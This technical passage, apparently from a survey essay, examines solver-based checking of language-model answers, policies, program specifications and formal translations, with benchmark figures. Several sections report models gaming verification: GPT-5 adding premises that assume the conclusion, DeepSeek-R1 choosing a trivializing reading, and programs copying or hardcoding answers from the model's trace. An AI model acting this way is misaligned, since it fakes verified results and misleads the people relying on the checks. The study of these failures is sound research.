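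The system splits the document into passages. For each one, a language model writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If the output is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then combines the passages and merges variables with similar meanings to produce the policy model. Its rules may include arithmetic but not quantifiers. An and colleagues argue that policies for human readers rarely need complex quantification.

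People can then vet the policy model. Fixed templates put the rules into English for them, so no language model can misstate the rules. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. The solver generates more tests directly from the rules. These tests skip translation, so a surprising verdict points to a mistake in the rules themselves. In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced an option to have the system revise a policy until it passes the customer's tests. Such a policy could still be wrong in cases that no test covers.

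To check an answer, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. The confidence score for each pair is the share of the three translations that entail P → C without contradicting P, since a translation that contradicts P entails P → C vacuously. If one model writes the opposite conclusion to the other two, the majority's version scores 2/3 and the other scores 1/3. By default, the system requires all three to agree.

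The solver then compares the pair with the policy model, M. There are seven possible findings, and the system reports the first that applies:

| Finding | Condition | Solver result |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | the text or its translation is too long | none |
| TranslationAmbiguous | confidence is below the threshold | none |
| NoTranslations | the policy has no variables for the text | none |
| Impossible | M entails ¬P | M ∧ P is unsatisfiable |
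| Invalid | M ∧ P entails ¬C | M ∧ P ∧ C is unsatisfiable |
| Valid | M ∧ P entails C | M ∧ P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | both are satisfiable |

The order matters because when M ∧ P is unsatisfiable, the conditions for "Invalid" and "Valid" also hold. M ∧ P was unsatisfiable when a passenger asked about a refund after being denied boarding on a flight that operated. The chatbot answered that a refund was due, and the checker returned "Impossible" with the two conflicting rules.

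In another example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to enter a park during the low season, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged it valid. The solver returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor buys credit and gets in and another in which the visitor buys none and doesn't. The checker can't determine that the answer is wrong because "there is an amount of credit that makes the visit affordable" needs a quantifier.

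A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the models translated, so the student's excuse with the fake doctor's note may pass. AWS expects the result to list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, alongside a `NO_TRANSLATIONS` finding. But the ranking AWS uses to pick an overall result doesn't include `NO_TRANSLATIONS`, so an application that reads only the overall result could miss the warning.

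### Accuracy on the benchmark

An and colleagues tested the checker on 563 question-answer pairs based on the ConditionalQA dataset. Of the answers, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, either removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models.

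The table gives measured soundness and recall. Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves.

| Checker | Measured soundness | Recall | Approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 (5.6%) |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 205 | 14 (6.8%) |
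| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 (7.8%) |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 671 | 49 (7.3%) |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 76 | 1 (1.3%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of approvals. LINC, an older system, translates text into first-order logic several times and takes a majority vote on the prover's verdicts. It made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 runs, compared with five for Amazon's checker. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals made with a single translation, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones.

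An and colleagues set a target of at least 99% measured soundness, which only their checker and LINC reached. But ten wrong approvals is a small sample, and they came from repeated runs of the same items, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. An and colleagues acknowledge that the altered answers may be unlike the mistakes chatbots make.

### What measured soundness rewards

A checker that never approved anything would have a measured soundness of 100%. One that approved 179 of these answers at random would make about 59 wrong approvals and still score 96.5%. Much of the gap between Amazon's checker and the judges likewise exists because Amazon's checker approves fewer answers. If the three judges approved only 179 answers, with the same share of wrong approvals as before, they would make about 14 wrong approvals and score 99.2%.

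An and colleagues accept that the measure rewards a checker for withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely a given request is to receive a wrong approval. Precision, the share of approvals that are right, instead indicates how far to trust an answer that the checker has approved.

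For 10,000 requests like those in the benchmark, the checker would approve about 1,000 correct answers and 59 wrong ones, and would withhold approval from about 5,700 correct answers. That may suit a bank with enough staff to handle the doubtful cases. Wrong approvals would make up about one in 170 of all requests, but a customer who sees an approved answer faces a risk of about one in 18 that it is wrong.

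AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without defining the figure. In An and colleagues' test, the checker detected 14.9% of correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have been 67.0% accurate. Only measured soundness was near 99%, and most readers would not take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean soundness.

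### Human vetting and feedback

Low recall partly reflects faults in the policy models. To measure the effect of vetting, An and colleagues had people revise the Ryanair model, which took several hours of work. They then compared the two versions on 62 test items:

| Ryanair policy model | Recall | Right approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 25.0% | 11 | 2 |
| Vetted | 45.5% | 20 | 0 |

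The reviewers held back only about a third of the items while revising the model, so the comparison may make the vetted version look better than it is. Some of the problems they found were in the policy itself. For example, the policy was unclear about whether a passenger who took a flight delayed by five hours could still claim a refund.

The checker's findings can also help a language model revise its answers. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the checker labels valid from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the two scenarios show the model which condition it left out. No "Impossible" answer became valid, as expected, since rewording an answer doesn't remove a conflict between the policy's rules.

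Feedback helped less on the benchmark, where three rounds raised the share of approved answers from 10.5% to 19.2%. When three language-model judges replaced the checker, the share rose from 23.8% to 73.4%. Approved answers aren't necessarily correct, though. The benchmark includes 14 questions that the source documents can't answer. After up to ten rounds, the judges had approved answers to nine of them, and Amazon's checker had approved an answer to one.

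### Program specifications

Language models also write specifications for programs. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, a specification usually includes a postcondition, which describes the result the code must produce. The verifier uses a solver to check whether the code guarantees that result. Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks other properties, such as whether the code terminates, but it allows any result.

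In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) audited model-written programs at three "failure surfaces", points where verification may not mean what a reader expects. The examples use code that should return the largest number in a list.

| Surface | What has to hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptance | The verifier accepts the proof. | The proof has a gap. |
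| B: binding | A postcondition refers to the separate specification. | The specification defines "largest" correctly, but no postcondition mentions it. |
| C: fidelity | The specification captures the requirement. | The specification accepts any result that is zero or more. |

Code that always returns 0 passes verification against the faulty specification in the last row, even though the right result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Testing the specification with a known wrong output reveals the fault. The postcondition is satisfiable together with the list 5, 3, 7 and the result 0, so it permits that wrong answer. Testing for statements that are always true would miss the fault, because "the result is zero or more" is false for negative results.

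The audit's main subject was a 2025 method by Yue Li and colleagues that uses Dafny as a stepping stone to Python code. Vempaty and colleagues ran it again with Claude Opus 4.7:

| Benchmark | Programs accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
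| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Most of the programs still worked, judging by the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, but Dafny's approval did not show this. The example in Li and colleagues' prompt also has no postcondition, and the model may have copied its form.

The last column needs careful reading because a postcondition without a reference can still be meaningful. One that states directly that the result is twice the input counts as a failure, while one that refers to a specification that is always true counts as a success. A missing postcondition is therefore stronger evidence than a missing reference.

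Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects code whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. Weak specifications may be the cause, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also produce these failures. Running a specification on outputs known to be right or wrong tests it more directly. Of the 1,316 programs on the second benchmark that were verified and passed their tests, only 535 also passed all the checks on their specifications.

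When people supply the specification, models have less room to prove something trivial, but the proof is harder. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies programs that manipulate memory, and it needs many annotations to guide the proof. A 16-line function that adds an item to a list needed 34 lines of annotations. Each model tried each function three times, once with the intended behaviour described in English and once with each of two formal versions, which made 2,727 attempts. VeriFast verified 855 of these, or 31.4%.

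The models could change the code's contract, which states what the code should do, but they mostly kept its meaning. Two or more people compared each contract with the original and found it equivalent in 87% of cases, stronger in 5% and weaker in 4%. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from English descriptions. The reviewers also disagreed most often about contracts written from English descriptions, because the English was ambiguous.

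Fan and colleagues then repaired 354 of the failed attempts by hand and classified the 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logical, such as a condition too weak to support the proof. The other 94% concerned VeriFast's syntax or the steps it needs spelled out. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all well behind current ones, and each had a single attempt without feedback from error messages. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to what models can do now.

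### Temporal specifications

NeuroNL2LTL checks requirements about time with two of the tests used on the refund policy. A language model first rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English, which a fixed program converts into linear temporal logic. A solver then rejects any formula that is unsatisfiable or always true, and a repair program tries to fix it.

Quansah and Bonnah report that 86.2% of the outputs passed these checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so fewer than a third of the formulas that passed had the intended meaning. They also report that the checks caught 28.4% of the wrong outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the pass rate, since that rate implies at most 19%.

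The checks were more useful in training. When the model received rewards for formulas that passed, the share of outputs equivalent to the reference formulas rose from 18.2% to 27.8%, although the reward did not use those reference formulas.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed. The most common fault, in 41 of them, was an operator that covered too much or too little of the formula. For example, "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" should become G(c → Fr). If G covers only the complaint, the result is Gc → Fr, which means "if there is a complaint at every moment, there is eventually a reply". Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is always true, so both pass. A single complaint that never gets a reply violates the first formula but not the second.

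## Whether the formula says what the text says

A solver proves things about formulas, so its verdict applies to the text only if the formulas mean the same as the sentences they translate. The solver can't test this because its only input is the formulas. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the result of an undetected mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate", since the derivation is valid but addresses a different question.

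An approval can be correct even if the translation is imperfect. It is enough that each premise sentence entails its formula and the conclusion's formula entails the conclusion's sentence. Then, if the premise formulas entail the conclusion's formula, the premise sentences entail the conclusion's sentence. Wrong approvals therefore come from premise formulas that add something to the text, or from a conclusion formula that leaves something out.

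### Mistranslating the refund argument

In the refund argument, c stands for a cancelled flight, d for a long delay, r for a refund being due and v for an accepted voucher. Each row of the table changes one premise and shows whether r follows.

| Mistranslation | Faulty formula | Passenger | Right verdict | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" becomes exclusive | (c ∨ d) ∧ ¬(c ∧ d) | long delay, then cancellation, no voucher | entailed | premises inconsistent |
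| "Unless" is reversed | d → (r ∨ ¬v) | no voucher | entailed | neither |
| "Unless" is reversed | d → (r ∨ ¬v) | accepted a voucher | neither | entailed |
| One concept gets two atoms | ¬w instead of ¬v | no voucher | entailed | neither |
| The exception disappears | d → r | no voucher | entailed | entailed |

In the fourth row, the translator used v, "accepted a voucher", in the delay rule but w, "took travel credit", for the same fact in the last premise. Nothing in the formulas makes v and w equivalent, so the solver finds a countermodel in which v is true and w is false.

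The verdict in the last row is correct even though the formula is wrong. d → r is stronger than the sentence, but the difference doesn't matter for a passenger without a voucher, so comparing the verdict with the known answer doesn't reveal the mistake. It appears only when a delayed passenger has accepted a voucher, because the checker then marks a refund as valid when it doesn't follow from the real premises.

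Some mistakes leave every formula and verdict unchanged. For example, if the translator records v as "the airline offered a voucher", v is true even for a passenger who declined the offer. Testing only the formulas can't reveal this mistake. A sentence the model can't translate at all does less harm, because a checker such as VeriCoT reports it as untranslatable.

### Sentences with more than one right formula

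"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) calls a formula faithful if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. The paper cites an audit by human readers in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. Comparing a translation with a single reference formula would therefore count many acceptable translations as wrong.

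A literal translation can make a sound inference look invalid because it leaves out assumptions the text does not state. *Know Your Limits*, a study of contracts, found that a substantial share of legally sound inferences do not follow formally without such assumptions. Adding them as premises, as VeriCoT does, can fix this, but the formulas then contain claims that are not in the text.

### Translating there and back

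*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests translations without a reference formula. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a new formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Each translation is a separate call, so the last one is made without access to the original rule. If the formulas differ, a model judges which translation went wrong first, and the system repairs it and redoes the ones after it, up to three times.

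They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with a fixed vocabulary for each set. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

| Rules | Translator | Judge of what went wrong | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 90.7% |
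| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT was a poor judge because it marked the first translation as faulty in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. The prompt caused most of this by telling it to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault.

To test whether rules that pass are translated more faithfully, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, smaller model compare each original rule with its back-translation. In the four runs where one model did everything else, the smaller model labeled the pair contradictory or unrelated for 15% of passing rules and 31% of failing rules. One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful,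 so most of these failures were false alarms. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong. With so few formulas, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

A more basic weakness of the design is that perfect second and third translations would reproduce whatever formula the first one wrote, so every rule would pass. If the first translation left the exception out of the delay rule, for example, the formula d → r would become "after a long delay, a refund is due", which would become d → r again. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a dropped condition can go undetected in this way. The test can still provide some evidence about the first translation, because wording that confuses a model once may well confuse it again. For example, in some of the 26 rules that no repair method could fix, the back-translation turned an exception into a positive statement, and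 the next translation reversed its meaning.

A person who read the original rule beside its back-translation would probably notice the missing "unless". That comparison is only as reliable as the back-translation, which is a reason to produce it with fixed templates like the ones Amazon uses to show its rules to reviewers.

### Testing formulas on cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) describes a method called Semantic Self-Verification, which tests each formula on examples. For every constraint in a puzzle, a language model writes one case that the constraint allows and one that it forbids, then translates both into logic. The solver checks that the formula is satisfiable together with the allowed case and unsatisfiable together with the forbidden one.

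In one of their puzzles, Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formula requires only that there be some type they don't both repair. The mistake shows up in the case where both repair televisions, which the formula allows but the puzzle forbids.

For the delay rule, the obvious pair of examples is two delayed passengers without vouchers, one who is due a refund and one who isn't. The formula with "unless" reversed fails this test because it allows the second case. But the formula without the exception, d → r, passes. To catch that error, the model would have to include a delayed passenger who has a voucher and is due no refund, which the sentence allows and the formula forbids. An exclusive "or" also passes unless one of the examples is a flight that was both delayed and cancelled. The delay rule has three atoms, which give eight possible cases, so two examples leave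 six untested.

The results were nevertheless very good. With GPT-4, the method verified answers to 21.7% of law-school admission questions, 75.2% of ProofWriter problems and intermediate shares of three other datasets, about 1,000 problems in all. After Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected wrong labels in the datasets, every verified answer was right. But these results only measure whether the answers were right, and a faulty formula such as d → r can give the right answer.

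With the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed:

- In two cases, the examples were too few. In one of these, the formula used a single atom for both "nice" and "kind", and no example described someone who was nice but not kind.
- In one case, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example.
- In two cases, the model had added constraints that were not in the problem.

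### Readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz use no language model in the check. Their tool analyses a sentence with the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, and a fixed program turns each possible reading into a formula. Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The tool rejects a formula only after it has examined every reading, and abstains if it can't finish the search or doesn't support a construction in the sentence.

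Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy when the tool doesn't abstain. When they used it to filter formulas before passing them to a solver, every answered problem had the correct answer. The tool's feedback also raised the share of faulty formulas that a language model corrected from 4.8% to 22.8%, or to 62.6% when the feedback included the closest reading, though that gave the model a correct formula to copy.

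The grammar can't determine which reading the writer intended, so it would certify the formula in which all students read the same book even if the writer meant different books. The tool also works one sentence at a time, so it can't detect that a refusal in one passage of Ryanair's refund policy has exceptions in another. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't express rules about ages and amounts.

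### Why agreement is not proof

Checking that two formulas are equivalent doesn't check either of them against the text. *ORSMT* (2026), which compares mathematical models of optimization problems with the code written for them, notes that a model and its code can match while both violate the same requirement in the source text.

Agreement among translators is stronger evidence that a formula is correct when their mistakes are independent. If three translators each misread 10% of rules independently, all three misread the same rule about once in a thousand. But if a fifth of those misreadings come from wording that every model misunderstands in the same way, all three produce the same wrong formula for at least 2% of rules, and adding more translators doesn't bring that below 2%.

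In practice, translations sometimes agree and are still wrong. Amazon's checker made ten wrong approvals even when all three of its translations agreed, though faults in the stored rules may have caused some of them. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a set of Chinese reasoning problems, combines independent translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but warns that shared misreadings may remain. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, use judges from two model families, which should make shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

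A larger failure occurred in spring 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined one book in which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalized. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

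### Translators that know the answer

A translator that knows the expected conclusion may adjust the premises to reach it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested for this on 303 logic problems. In one experiment, a model wrote the premises and the theorem in Lean, then had to prove the theorem in a separate call without changing either. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it assumed the conclusion.

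Comparing the output of the two calls exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely made any, but its premises were sometimes wrong from the start. In one problem, a premise said where someone had won, while the conclusion was about which event they had won, so the argument needed another premise connecting the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that treating the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then treated it that way. The resulting Lean file was internally consistent, so the comparison did not reveal the error.

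When a single call did both the translating and the proving, Kim and colleagues found no systematic pattern of this kind. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied models that write programs to solve scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks. The model is supposed to describe the problem and leave the search to the program. A judge model labeled 2,000 traces and programs from three models, and agreed with human labels on 94% of the paragraphs checked. In 85% of the traces, the model started to solve the problem itself by trying values or ruling them out. Such attempts took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

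Most programs then ignored that work and computed the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took over at least part of the trace's answer:

| What the program does | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the trace's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Has part of the answer written into it | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in a way chosen to reach the answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
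| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

A program that prints an answer copied from the trace doesn't independently check that answer, because the two would agree even if the answer were wrong. The usual test of a program's output can't detect the copying. All 26 such programs whose trace had the right answer passed the test.

Agreement between the program and the trace is stronger evidence when the program searches for the answer independently, but the model may still have misunderstood the problem in the same way both times. Of the 84 independent programs whose traces had a wrong answer, 37 printed that same wrong answer.

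Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. In two of the datasets, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the model couldn't write the answer into the program. The number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, with no loss of accuracy.

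Hiding the values requires a problem whose values can be separated from its structure. This is often possible in policy checking. Amazon's checker, for example, translates a policy before it sees any customer's question. But hiding the values doesn't prevent ordinary mistranslations. A model can reverse an "unless" just as easily when the passenger's name has been replaced with "Person1".

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

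Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully, even with a device that solves the halting problem (determining whether a program will ever stop). Their argument concerns systems that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or by reporting that the text has none.

Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of these, p, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, the n in the definition doesn't exist, and neither does r. Bastounis and colleagues say the statement then has no faithful translation, so the system has to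 determine whether n exists.

No program can do this for every polynomial. For any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n, and nine unknowns are enough. Deciding whether the book's n exists can therefore mean deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input. A device that solves the halting problem can test one input at a time, but if the program stops on all of them, the search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other use of the device works in every case. Definitions that alternate more often between "for all" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, and there is no limit to how hard they can get.

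Lean may accept the proof despite the problem. For example, with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solves the equation, so the book's n doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The theorem is sound, but what it shows about translation depends on how we understand the task. Bastounis and colleagues call a text ambiguous when it may define something that doesn't exist. Choosing between two readings of "or" is a different problem, and the theorem does not measure how hard it is.

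They also don't let the system answer "I don't know", so the theorem doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes gives that answer and is right whenever it gives any other. Clark and Katz's tool answers "I don't know" whenever its search is incomplete. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would have to do so in many cases.

It is also debatable whether a text about something that doesn't exist can be translated faithfully. In 1905, Bertrand Russell analysed "the present King of France is bald" as the claim that there is exactly one such king and that he is bald. On this view the sentence is false but can still be written as a formula. The textbook's remark would become "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for the resulting r". A system can write that formula without establishing whether n exists, which leaves the hard question to whoever tries to prove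 the formula. Peter Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who uses such a sentence makes no claim that could be true or false. His view is closer to what Bastounis and colleagues assume.

The theorem matters little in narrow domains with a fixed vocabulary. A policy might mention "the first delayed flight on the booking", but a booking lists finitely many flights, so a program can check whether any was delayed. With the four atoms of the refund argument, there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 formulas that differ in meaning, and a solver can distinguish any two of them. The hard part is knowing which one the airline meant, and that requires asking the airline.

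A fixed vocabulary can also cause mistranslations. Some of the Texas rules that Amrollahi and colleagues couldn't repair needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, so the two translations used different substitutes.

### A correct proof that doesn't match its text

Bastounis and colleagues also examine OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but they argue that it doesn't verify the paper's argument, because the two differ in their intermediate steps.

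One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. The paper's argument uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³, and the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Lean has therefore not checked the paper's version, but the mismatch is no evidence that the paper is wrong, because both sums converge in two dimensions. A second estimate, for the pressure, differs in both its statement and its proof.

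A different proof may be good enough when the goal is to establish a theorem, but a checker for reasoning traces is supposed to test the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues asked a GPT-6 model for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A trace checker whose translator repaired mistakes in this way would approve the faulty step.

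*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean, argues that a translation can't be completely faithful to the text because written proofs leave gaps that a formal proof has to fill.

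## What checking costs on real traces and rule sets

Refund policies and reasoning traces rarely resemble Haken's seating formulas, which become too hard for any CDCL solver once they are large enough. In the published measurements on rules and traces, most of the delay comes from the language models that write the formulas. The solver's search becomes the bottleneck mainly in certain kinds of tasks, such as scheduling.

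### Formula sizes and solver times

An and colleagues ran Amazon's policy translator on a 274-page document with about 500 tokens per page. It produced 1,968 variables, 1,467 rules and 600 datatypes, which are lists of allowed values such as ticket classes. That is about seven variables and five rules per page, and the counts grew smoothly with the length of the text. Even if every variable were simply true or false, the number of rows in a truth table for this policy would have 593 digits.

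Amazon's checker takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average. An and colleagues attribute this to the three model calls that translate the answer, but they don't report solver times separately. We can't infer solver times from the "TooComplex" finding, because it depends on the length of the text and its translation, not on search time. The rules may multiply variables by each other, so the solver isn't guaranteed to finish on every problem. If a chatbot revises an answer three times, the four checks add 20 to 60 seconds.

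The imbalance is clearer in the roundtrip study by Amrollahi and colleagues, where z3 settled every equivalence query on the 227 Texas rules in under a second. A rule that goes through all three rounds of repair can take 15 model calls (three for the original translations and up to four in each round), not counting syntax corrections.

Solvers time out on some real rule sets. In Vatsa and colleagues' study of access policies, 26 of 546 comparisons (4.8%) timed out. Their formulas involve file-name patterns, which are harder to compare than simple conditions.

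Other failures come from how a model writes the formulas. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for z3, read the results and try again. Before training, 41.3% of solver calls from their smallest model (four billion parameters) ended in an error, and another 10.3% returned no verdict. After training, the rates on the same problems fell to 19.0% and 0.4%. These figures don't separate timeouts from other failures, but difficult searches can't explain most of the original failures, since the problems were no easier after training.

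### Why most of these formulas are easy

Eligibility rules tend to form short chains, in which facts about a person establish a status and the status brings an entitlement. Once a question supplies the facts, unit propagation can often follow the chain to its end without the solver guessing any variable's value.

Large policies also divide into parts that have little to do with each other, such as parental leave and travel expenses. Suppose a policy leaves 100 atoms undecided. There may be 2¹⁰⁰ cases if all the atoms interact, but there are only 640 if they fall into 20 separate groups of five, since each group has 32. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how long a check will take.

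### Where hard formulas come from

A formula becomes hard to check when many alternatives remain open and each choice restricts the others. For example, thirty talks can be assigned to ten time slots in 10³⁰ ways. Moving one talk to free a room may create a clash for a speaker in another slot, so the talks can't be scheduled in small, separate groups. A long trace can have the same structure if many steps leave an "either … or" open and later steps connect the alternatives.

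Checking whether two circuits or programs always give the same output can be hard too, because the solver has to rule out a difference on every input. Comparing two designs for a multiplication circuit is a well-known difficult case.

Counting a formula's solutions takes more work than checking whether one exists. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of packing 50 widgets into boxes of four and six, which can be done in four ways. A solver that stops at the first solution can't count them. It could instead exclude each solution it finds and search again, but this takes one query per solution and a final one to show that there are no more, so a formula with a billion solutions needs a different method.

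Logic grids, the puzzles about who lives in which house, let researchers vary the difficulty. ZebraLogic, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 of them. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has (6!)⁶ possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁷. ZebraLogic also grades each puzzle by the number of conflicts that occur while z3 solves it. A puzzle without conflicts needs no backtracking. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, solved 81% of the puzzles overall but fewer than half of the largest ones.

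A solver can get through thousands of conflicts per second, so puzzles that defeated o1 are easy for z3. The scale measures how hard it is to carry out the search in writing. Models that pass the search to z3 can do much better, as Ganguly and colleagues' results on ZebraLogic show:

| Model size | All four attempts correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 12.0% | 71.5% |
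| 9 billion | 41.0% | 79.0% |
| 27 billion | 82.5% | 96.5% |

All of these models could call z3, even before training. The scores may not be directly comparable with o1's, because most tasks in Ganguly and colleagues' collection are multiple-choice.

### How the number of queries grows

A checker that tests each step and its negation against the earlier steps needs two queries per step. Testing every pair of n steps for a conflict takes n(n − 1)/2 queries. A checker could also look for every minimal conflicting set, which is a contradictory set of statements that becomes satisfiable when any one of them is removed.

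| Steps | Two queries per step | One query per pair | Most minimal conflicting sets possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 190 | 184,756 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,225 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 200 | 4,950 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

Testing steps in pairs takes more computation than testing them all together, and it can miss conflicts. In the refund argument, "the airline cancelled", "if the airline cancelled, a refund is due" and "no refund is due" can't all be true, but any two of them can. A single query about all three finds the contradiction. Testing pairs is useful mainly for showing a reader which two statements clash.

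The values in the last column of the table can occur in practice. Suppose a flight has nine free seats and a trace contains 20 separate claims, each saying that a different standby passenger boarded. Any ten of these claims conflict with the number of seats, but any nine are consistent with it, so each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten claims gives a different minimal conflicting set.

Once the contradiction is known, finding one such set takes at most n more queries. The checker removes each statement in turn, putting it back only if the remaining statements are no longer contradictory. One set is usually enough for an error report.

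Model calls also add up, since VeriCoT may try three times to translate a step before it asks a model for missing premises. If each step took as long as one of Amazon's checks, checking a 50-step trace one step at a time would take about 4 to 13 minutes.

### Keeping the solver running

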